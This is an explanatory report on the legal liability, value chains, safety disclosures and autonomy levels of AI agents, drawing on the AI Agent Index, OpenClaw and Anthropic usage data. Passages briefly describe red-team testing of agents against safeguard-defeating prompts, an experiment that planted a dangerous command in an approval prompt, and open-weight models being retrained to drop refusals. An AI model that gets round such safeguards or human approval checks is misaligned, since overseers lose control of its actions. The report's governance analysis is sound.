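# The law and AI agents: who builds them, who answers for them and what the rules miss

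## What is an AI agent, and why is its safety a legal question?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, rather than just describe the flights as a chatbot would. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run office workflows. Most of the agents now in the news run on large language models, which also power chatbots. There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. It instead describes the features agents have in common: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

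An AI agent can spend money, delete files and send messages in someone else's name. When it does one of these things wrongly, courts and legislators have to decide who pays for the loss and who should have prevented it.

### How an agent works

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop of planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. They use "plan" loosely, for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

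Suppose a consultant in Miami types "Get me to San Jose for a meeting on 3 March, back on the 5th, flights under $400" into a travel firm's booking agent. Software sends this instruction to a language model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a flight search, a hotel search and a payment function. The model returns text containing a plan (find flights, book one, find a hotel) and a request, in a fixed format, to run the flight search for those dates. Because a language model cannot search anything by itself, the software reads the request, runs the search and sends the results back to the model as new text.

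The search results show fares to San Jose, California, starting at $460 and a fare to San José, Costa Rica, that costs $310. Only the Costa Rican fare fits the budget, so the model outputs a request to buy it. The payment function charges the stored card and returns a confirmation number. On the next pass, the model requests a hotel in Costa Rica because the ticket now in its input is for Costa Rica. The loop ends with a message that the trip is booked.

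The agent chose Costa Rica based on a goal, a budget and a search result. Nobody told it to make that choice, and no line of the software specified it. The agent then compounded the error with the hotel booking. IMDA illustrates this pattern with an ordering agent that invents a stock figure early on and then buys far too much or far too little in later steps. The loop also makes agents useful. If the payment had failed, the model could have tried another flight without anyone having written instructions for that case.

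### The model and the scaffold

The scaffold is everything around the model: the tools, memory, instructions and permissions, and the code that runs the loop. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. The report also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

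The scaffold, the software around a model, has a large effect on what the model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source scaffolds, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 problems were solved by all five. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the differences may be smaller for stronger ones.

Safety varies with the scaffold too. Agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks in physical or simulated spaces, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. That result may not hold for tasks as different as buying plane tickets. Still, a safety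 test of the model alone is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that someone later builds on it.

The harm an AI agent can do depends largely on its tools and permissions, even when the model stays the same. If the booking agent has only a flight search, the worst it can do is recommend a flight to the wrong San Jose, and the consultant will probably notice. If it also has the payment function, the same mistake costs $310, perhaps with no refund. If it instead controls a web browser, it can do whatever a person at that browser could do, which may include emailing the client or cancelling someone else's trip.

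IMDA assesses risk along these lines. Its factors include whether an agent can only read data or also change it, whether it can reach outside systems, and how easily someone can reverse its actions. How freely the agent acts within its permissions, its autonomy level, is a separate factor. It also matters where a limit sits. An instruction to stay under $400 is a sentence that the model may fail to follow, while a payment function that rejects larger charges works whatever the model outputs. IMDA prefers limits in the software itself for riskier actions. (No spending limit would have caught the Costa Rican ticket, which was within budget. A confirmation screen that named the country might have.)

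*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that because an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, a law that classifies a model or product in advance can miss risk that appears only when someone connects a new tool.

### Five roles behind one booking

Few travel firms train language models. Suppose this one hired a start-up to build its booking agent, and the start-up rents its model from a large AI company.

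The AI company is the model provider because it trained the general-purpose model the agent runs on. The start-up is the agent developer because it designed the agent by joining the model to a scaffold. It wrote the standing instructions, picked the tools and decided when the agent must stop and ask. The data company that owns the flight search is a tool supplier. The travel firm is the deployer because it puts the agent to work under its own authority. The consultant in Miami, who gives the agent its task, is the user. These five make up the value chain, the sequence of parties that produces an agent's action.

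One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both agent developer and deployer, and an AI company that sells a finished agent on its own model is both model provider and agent developer. The labels also vary between documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a model to a particular use, which would cover the start-up and possibly the travel firm. The paper also finds that no single entity controls the whole chain.

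In single-purpose AI products, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and the deployer often create the system together, so both know or can foresee the possible harms. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm. The company that trained the booking agent's model, for example, may never have heard of the travel firm.

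### Duties before harm, liability after it

AI agents already raise questions under existing law. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, lists some of them: whether an agent's actions bind its user under contract law, how to divide liability for harm among users, developers and intermediaries, and whether any of those parties could face criminal charges.

Lawmakers can control the risk in two ways, and most legal systems use both. They can impose duties that a regulator can enforce before anyone gets hurt, such as testing a product, documenting how it works and setting up a system for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act mainly takes this approach. Or they can leave courts to order compensation after harm occurs. Liability works only if a victim has the evidence and the money to sue, but it doesn't require an official to guess in advance what will go wrong, and the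 prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to take care.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for wrongs that another commits while acting on its behalf.

Negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the British rule to the 1932 case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid acts that could foreseeably injure those closely affected by them. Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove a lack of care. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a workaround for cases where complicated technology and manufacturing make causation or foreseeability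 hard to establish. The claimant must still find the right defendant and, under product liability rules, usually show a defect.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent, although it seems a natural fit. If a clerk at the travel firm had carelessly booked the wrong San Jose, the firm would answer for the clerk. An AI agent, however, is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, conclude that software can be neither an employee nor an "agent" in the legal sense, because American agency law defines agency as a relationship between two persons. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does, whereas agency law presupposes one principal and one agent.

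Legal writing on software agents is older than language models. In *A legal theory for autonomous artificial agents*, Chopra and White (2011) devoted chapters to contracts, attribution of knowledge and liability in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. They also argued for legal personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes, however, that tort law still treats AI systems as objects. The software has changed since 2011. Earlier agents handled narrow tasks under rigid rules, according to Mukherjee and Chang, and a programmer could in principle predict what such a program would do next.

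### Control and foresight

Legal duties that apply before harm and liability that applies after it both work best when an identifiable person controls the technology and can foresee what it will do. A regulator has to know who must run a test and what the test should cover. A court has to connect the harm to something a particular defendant did or failed to do.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that tort law can handle AI as long as either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee its uses and harms. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot can read the draft before signing it, and so is responsible for its errors. The maker of a narrow diagnostic tool knows what doctors will use it for. An AI agent weakens both the user's control and the developer's foresight.

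Every party had some influence on the wrong ticket and can point to another that could have prevented it. The consultant typed an ambiguous city name. The data company's search correctly returned both cities, and the model selected the wrong one. The start-up had built a confirmation step, but the travel firm had turned it off because customers kept abandoning their purchases. The model provider had tested its model, but never with this flight search.

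Real agents take stranger steps than this. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run at a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and proposed delivering goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie, though nobody at Anthropic had specified any of this.

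Testing and documentation run into the same difficulty as lawsuits. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only inside a particular agent, with its own tools and surroundings. The start-up and the travel firm know the surroundings but depend on the provider for information about the model, so no party has everything it needs for a full risk assessment. Kolt (2026) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies for an unreliable human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions very quickly.

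The problem of foresight is easy to overstate. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports an argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts can treat such failures as foreseeable in general, even when nobody could have predicted the specific instance. That seems right for the booking agent, since confusing two cities with the same name is a predictable mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly concedes that, although one prompt may lead to hundreds of decisions, a user can foresee the steps that a task obviously requires, and users will be able to foresee more as the failures of agents become widely known. But *Acting with AI* argues that general foreseeability cannot determine how to divide the fault. It helps to establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but not how much of the blame belongs to the start-up, the travel firm or the model provider.

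There will often be someone to sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a government department that configures an agent, gives it credentials and presents it to citizens as acting for the department. A court would probably treat that agent as the department's instrument and hold the department bound by the agent's actions. The travel firm is in much the same position. But the easiest party to sue may have had little control over the fault. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An employee who approves an agent's actions without seeing what led to them could easily become one.

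One answer is to make liability follow control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would hold whoever controls a layer liable when that layer fails. A company would not be responsible for parts it cannot change just because it owns the finished system. This works well when a single part fails, such as a flight search that returns false prices. The Costa Rican ticket is harder because the search and the payment function both worked as intended, and the mistake arose from the combination.

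*Law at the Speed of AI* describes California's suit against OpenAI as an early test of responsibility along the chain. The suit concerns models and agents that one company operated itself. A suit over a start-up's agent running on a rented model would raise the same questions, but with several defendants, each holding part of the evidence. The AI Act assigns duties along the chain, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that, as of October 2026, no regime divided responsibility among the model provider, the suppliers of the scaffold and tools, the deployer and the person who reviews the agent's work.

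## Who builds AI agents, and which parts does each builder control?

OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and runs the computer the agent works on. The start-up that built the travel firm's booking agent wrote only the scaffold. Other builders include software companies whose customers assemble agents from templates, volunteers who publish agent software for free, and people who run that software on a laptop at home.

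What a builder controls determines what it could have done to prevent a harm. The usual pattern is as follows, though individual products vary.

| Builder | Model | Scaffold | Tools | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model company selling its own agent | Trains it | Writes it | Chooses them, but doesn't control outside websites | Often hosts the agent |
| Start-up on a rented model | Chooses which to rent | Writes it | Chooses them | Depends on the product |
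| Enterprise platform | Chooses it, or lets the customer choose | Writes most of it | Offers a menu | Leaves it to the customer |
| Customer of an enterprise platform | Sometimes chooses it | Fills in instructions and triggers | Picks from the menu and sets permissions | Controls it |
| Open-source project | No control | Writes the published version | Little control over add-ons | No control |
| Person running an open-source agent | Chooses it, and can alter an open-weight model | Can rewrite it | Chooses them | Controls it |

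### Owning the model and renting it

A model company that sells its own agent can fix a fault in any layer. If the agent keeps buying things without asking, the company can retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions or block purchases in software. A start-up that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it, and the provider can change the model, raise its price or retire it.

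A company that rents a model still has a lot of control over its agent. Perplexity, a search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They note that Perplexity has direct access to the place where the agent acts because it supplies the browser. They also found that Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive steps. Perplexity could add those stops to Comet no matter who trained the model.

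One agent may also use several models. In October 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting platform owned by Microsoft, launched Copilot Fusion. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a coding task. If such an agent deletes the wrong file, someone first has to work out which model requested the deletion.

No builder fully controls the tools an agent uses, because agents act on websites and databases that belong to other people. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol saves developers from writing a new connection for every tool, but it also means a tool supplier may have no relationship with the company whose agent uses its tool.

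### ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for managing sales and customers. With its Breeze product, a business can create an agent by filling in a template, without writing code. An estate agency might use Breeze to build an agent that updates a client's record whenever an enquiry arrives.

OpenAI would supply the model for that agent, since Breeze supports only OpenAI models and selects one automatically. HubSpot would supply the template, the connection to the client records and a protective filter. The estate agency would write the instructions, choose the event that starts the agent and decide whether a person must approve its actions. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

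It's unclear who designed this agent. HubSpot looks like the developer, but if the agent overwrites the wrong records, the faulty instruction may have come from the estate agency, which is also the deployer. Staufer and colleagues describe agents like this as a joint product of the platform, which can't anticipate every use, and the business, which can't inspect how the model behaves.

OpenAI controls nearly all of these parts in ChatGPT Agent. The agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a command line that has limited network access. The user must approve sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI tested the finished agent for invented facts, hacking ability and resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, among other things. It published the results in a system card, a document that describes a system's risks and how its developer tested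 for them.

HubSpot would struggle to do the same for the estate agency's agent, which doesn't exist until the agency fills in the template. It could test typical templates, but Staufer and colleagues found no published evaluation of that kind. They found that the security firm PacketLabs had tried to break into Breeze, but HubSpot gave neither the method nor the results.

ChatGPT Agent is less safe than Breeze agents in some respects, despite its unified control. Breeze agents mostly work on a company's own records and internal tools, which limits the damage they can do to outsiders. ChatGPT Agent can act on websites across the internet, and people use the same chat window for harmless questions and real purchases. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will set off an action with consequences.

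### How the AI Agent Index chose its agents

The *AI Agent Index* is the most detailed public record of who makes agents and what they disclose. Its researchers used language models to find 95 candidate agents. They checked the list against other directories, consulted two experts on the Chinese market and then screened the candidates by hand.

To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things in its surroundings and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be prominent, which it could show by any one of 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars (a star is a user's public bookmark), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety groups. The agent also had to be a public, general-purpose product that someone without programming skills could set up. This last requirement excluded GitHub Copilot, which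 only writes code. Claude Code passed because people can use it for general tasks.

Thirty agents qualified as of 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each, including the legal entity behind the agent, its model, its stop controls and its safety tests. A second researcher reviewed each of the 1,350 fields. The team used only public information and ran no tests of its own. It gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments.

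### Who makes the 30 agents

Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, five work through a browser or operate a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms for automating office work. American companies make 21 and Chinese companies make five. The other four come from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and Manus's developer, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

The website of the AI Agent Index lists five agents from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. These three companies make a third of the agents in the index and supply the models for most of the rest. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. This slightly overstates the dependence, because Chinese developers run their own models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in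 February 2026, applies the finding only to agents from outside China.

Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, which makes it easier for a business to leave a provider that raises its prices. But if the alternatives are the other two model families, the industry still depends on the same few companies.

### What the makers disclose about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Only four agents have system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the researchers documented third-party testing for only three agents.

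Disclosure varies widely between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had information in one. Enterprise platforms tend to publish certificates for data security and legal compliance instead. Those certificates help customers worried about leaks, but they don't show whether an agent will delete the wrong records.

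Half of the agents in the AI Agent Index come with a published safety framework from their developer. Many of these frameworks deal mainly with the underlying model, although an agent's safety also depends on its scaffold. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents show the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The totals have changed as the researchers corrected the data. The University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the latest version of the paper gives 227. Browser agents had the largest share of empty safety fields in the university's figures, at 64%. In the latest version, enterprise agents do, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. The sample includes only five browser agents, so a few corrections can change their percentage a lot, and the order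 of the top two probably means little.

A company with an empty field may still have tested its agent for safety and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages. Still, every company had the chance to point out published material that the researchers had overlooked, and few did. A test that nobody outside the company can see is also of little use to someone deciding whether to trust an agent.

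The *Index* covers prominent agents, so it is less informative about ordinary builders. It also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents for a single profession, such as law. Smaller developers may disclose less because they have no safety staff. But an earlier edition included academic projects, and Staufer and colleagues recall that the developers of those projects were more likely to reply.

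### OpenClaw and agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw, one of the most popular agents of 2026, began spreading rapidly a few weeks after the *Index*'s cutoff. It is a free, open-source personal agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. Willison (2026) dates its first code to 25 November 2025. *Agents Unleashed* describes people using it to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars and was the site's sixth most-starred project.

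A user installs OpenClaw on a computer and gives it access to a language model, along with passwords or keys for email and other accounts. The agent can then change files, run commands and act through those accounts. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models OpenClaw can use, as well as models stored on the user's computer.

OpenClaw can also extend itself by installing "skills", which are mostly written instructions for doing a task, or by changing its own code. After a few months, a user may be running a scaffold that no single person designed.

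The person running OpenClaw on a laptop is both the user and the deployer. That person also does much of the agent developer's work by choosing the model, skills and permissions, perhaps without being able to program. An OpenClaw user does this work alone, whereas the start-up and the travel firm shared it for the booking agent.

OpenClaw has no ordinary manufacturer either. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and moving the project to an independent foundation with OpenAI's sponsorship (Adela, 2026, *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*). *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, found that a group of volunteers was still managing it. Some maintainers have employers with an interest in the software. GitHub's *openclaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it* names an engineer at Red Hat and two people at the foundation.

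Companies have grown up around the project, but most seem to be tiny. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that in April 2026 more than 180 start-ups had combined revenue of just over $320,000 a month, an average of about $1,800 each. A victim who won a case against one of them might not collect much.

Thousands more people contribute skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. According to *Governance by Design*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

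Few people appear to check this material. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills whose text they could analyse, 85% contained signs of at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network. This figure may overstate the danger, because they searched for patterns in the text and a web address could count as a sign of network access. Many useful skills also need the network.

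Automated scanners don't make up for the lack of human review. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all covered. Xiong and Zhang then had two people review a sample of 180 skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills these reviewers judged to deserve a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills with complete records, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

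Xiong and Zhang found that the creation of new skills peaked in March, and that changes to OpenClaw's own code fell by more than half between May and June. Development continued, however, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major new version in September that is easier to install. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) surveys many similar projects in several programming languages, so a rule aimed at OpenClaw alone would miss much of this activity.

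### What open-weight models change

Dependence on three model families means that an outage, a price change or a fall in safety at one provider could affect hundreds of agents, according to Leon Staufer, the *Index*'s lead author, in the University of Cambridge's announcement. He adds that this dependence creates opportunities for safety testing and monitoring. A provider can correct a fault in its model once for everybody who rents it, and can close the account of someone who uses the model to commit fraud.

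Open-weight models remove that point of control. Once a builder has downloaded the parameters, the original provider can't see what the model is doing, force an update or cut off access. The builder can also train the model further, for example to comply with requests it used to refuse. A person running an agent at home then controls both the model and everything around it.

This was a minor concern while open-weight models were too weak to complete long tasks. A more capable model makes the same freely available scaffold more useful, and more dangerous if misused. *ASTELD* counts more than 350 models in use with OpenClaw, which suggests much more variety than in the *Index*. But the count doesn't show how much each model is used, and GPT, Claude and Gemini could still account for most of the use.

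An agent can have an open-source scaffold without an open-weight model. The scaffold's code is public for seven of the 30 agents in the *Index*, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anyone can alter that code, but someone who runs it on OpenAI's or Google's closed models still depends on those companies.

An outside company can still control access to an agent built on an open-weight model. The largest of these models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so many people use them through a hosting company. The host can keep logs and close accounts, much as a model provider can, but it didn't train the model and may know little about its weaknesses. Some users have good reasons to want a model that no outsider controls. A hospital could run one on its own servers to keep patient records in the building and avoid rebuilding its agent whenever a provider retires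 a model.

### How many builders are there?

Nobody seems to have counted the builders of AI agents, and the available figures measure different things. Staufer and colleagues cite a directory of more than 600 agent systems and products, 20 times as many as the *Index* covers. Such directories mostly miss agents that companies build for their own use.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

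These percentages don't describe the typical business. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of the survey's 1,719 respondents, who came from 97 countries, worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper with a nationally representative sample, found that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share using agents must have been lower. Large firms use AI more, so the figure rises to 32% when the paper weights firms by number of employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys from late 2025 and found estimates of AI adoption ranging from 18% to 78%, depending partly on this weighting.

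Code repositories show how quickly people have taken up coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. GitHub's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), show that agents started 110 million pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in September 2026. That was more than 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March.

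These are measures of activity, however, and a single builder can account for much of it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, in a snapshot from October 2025, GitHub Copilot's coding agent alone had made over 1.1 million changes across 85,739 projects.

Usage figures for agents that people run themselves are large but uncertain. *Governance by Design* estimates from website traffic and downloads that OpenClaw had over two million monthly users in March 2026. *ASTELD* repeats figures of three million users and 500,000 running copies for April. The number of skills is also uncertain. *Governance by Design* puts the active total in March at about 3,500, roughly a tenth of the number Xiong and Zhang reconstructed for the same month.

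The closest figure to a count of builders comes from GitHub, which in 2025 counted 1.1 million public repositories that use a software kit for connecting to a language model (repeated in *More than 1.1 million public repositories now use an LLM SDK*). Many of those repositories hold simple chatbots or abandoned experiments, and the count leaves out private code, where most companies keep their products. But if only one in a hundred held a working agent, there would be 11,000 agents, far more than the 30 whose safety disclosures the *Index* examined.

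## How independently do agents act, and can a law measure it?

Two businesses can buy the same agent and give it very different amounts of freedom. One might let it pay bills overnight, while the other makes an employee confirm every payment. A law that sets stricter rules for more independent agents has to distinguish between these two uses.

One way to measure an agent's independence is the scale behind the ratings in the AI Agent Index. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user. Their five levels, L1 to L5, are named for the user's remaining role.

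### One pile of invoices at five levels

Suppose an accounts clerk at a bakery chain uses an agent to help pay about 40 supplier invoices a week. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the invoices get paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The clerk decides what to do and makes each payment. The agent looks up an order or checks a total when the clerk asks. |
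| L2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the pile. The clerk can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the payments, and asks the clerk things like which supplier to pay first when cash is short. The clerk can ask for changes but may be unable to take over. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent pays by itself. It stops only when it gets stuck or when a payment needs approval under a rule, such as any payment over $5,000. |
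| L5 | Observer | The agent pays everything. The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. |

Now a fraudster sends an invoice for $3,200 in the flour supplier's name, with a new account number. At L1 the clerk enters the number and may notice that it has changed. At L2 the clerk might notice the change if the clerk, rather than the agent, handles that invoice. At L3 the clerk will probably learn of the change only if the agent asks about it. At L4 the agent pays without asking because the amount is under the limit, although a rule about changed bank details would have stopped the payment. At L5 the clerk finds the payment in the log after the money has gone.

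Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can keep a very capable agent at L1 by making it wait for instructions, and a simple agent can run at L5 if it only processes calculations in the background.

### What a level leaves out

An autonomy level doesn't show how much damage an agent can do. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy and three other dimensions. Efficacy is the agent's ability to affect the world. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through many subgoals that the agent must balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything people can do with their minds.

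They give the same autonomy grade, 3, to AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game of Go, while Claude gets 3 because it can operate a computer. The bakery could create a similar gap through the access it gives an agent. An L4 agent that can pay three approved suppliers up to $200 each is much less risky than one with full access to the bank account.

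The efficacy scale needs work before a regulator could use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent partly by whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical objects. An agent that pays invoices through a bank's software doesn't fit any of these categories, because it spends real money without a human intermediary and without acting on a physical object.

Usage data also suggest that autonomy and risk don't always rise together. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents from 1 to 10 on both measures for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. The scores are a model's rough judgements, and Anthropic couldn't tell which actions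 were simulated, but the pattern is plausible.

### How the *Index* rated 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues used public documents to rate agents on the L1 to L5 scale. They rated chat agents L1 to L3 because these typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They rated browser agents L4 to L5. Browser Use, like Comet, leaves the user little chance to steer once a task has begun.

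On enterprise platforms, the AI that helps an employee design an agent works at L1 to L2. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a record changes.

Individual products can span several levels too. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, which extends above the usual range for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues note that a single chat product can answer ordinary questions at L1 and carry out long research tasks at L3 to L5.

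The *Index* found few documented approval steps. Three command-line agents require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents require it for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a mode for watching critical actions live. The first two counts leave out HubSpot Breeze's default approval step.

Twenty of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop them. Four others can run autonomously but document no way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They may have a stop button that their documents don't mention. If they have none, they offer less control than L5, which includes an emergency off switch. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use, so the bakery might have to halt its ordering agent to stop a bad payment.

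### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long people leave Claude Code, its coding agent, to work alone, which a rating based on documents doesn't show. It timed each turn from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. *SWE-chat* (2026), published in April, analyzed real coding sessions and put the same percentile at 55 minutes.

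More recent evidence mostly concerns the size of the tasks people hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of OpenAI's Codex during the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. In November, OpenAI said its agents were completing, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

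*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in much less than eight hours. Larger tasks still matter for supervision, because the user hands over more decisions at once.

By contrast, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) concludes from businesses' daily AI use that employees start and supervise most of it during working hours. If agents were working around the clock, weekend use should have grown, but Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Sunday's 6.5% share of company card transactions.

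The data are better evidence that people start agents than that they supervise them. An agent that someone starts on Tuesday morning and ignores until lunch counts as weekday use. Even at L5, the bakery's agent would also be idle on Sundays if suppliers sent their invoices during the week.

### Do people check what they approve?

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

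Users who do get approval prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

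Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. But fatigue explains why testers refused less often as a session went on more easily than low stakes do.

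The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more when the question is broader and comes up less often, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

An agent that asks for help at the right moments would need fewer prompts, but studies disagree on how readily agents ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* found the reverse, with the agent asking in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 3.5% to 5.2%. A rule that relies on agents to ask would be unwise.

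### Basing legal duties on autonomy

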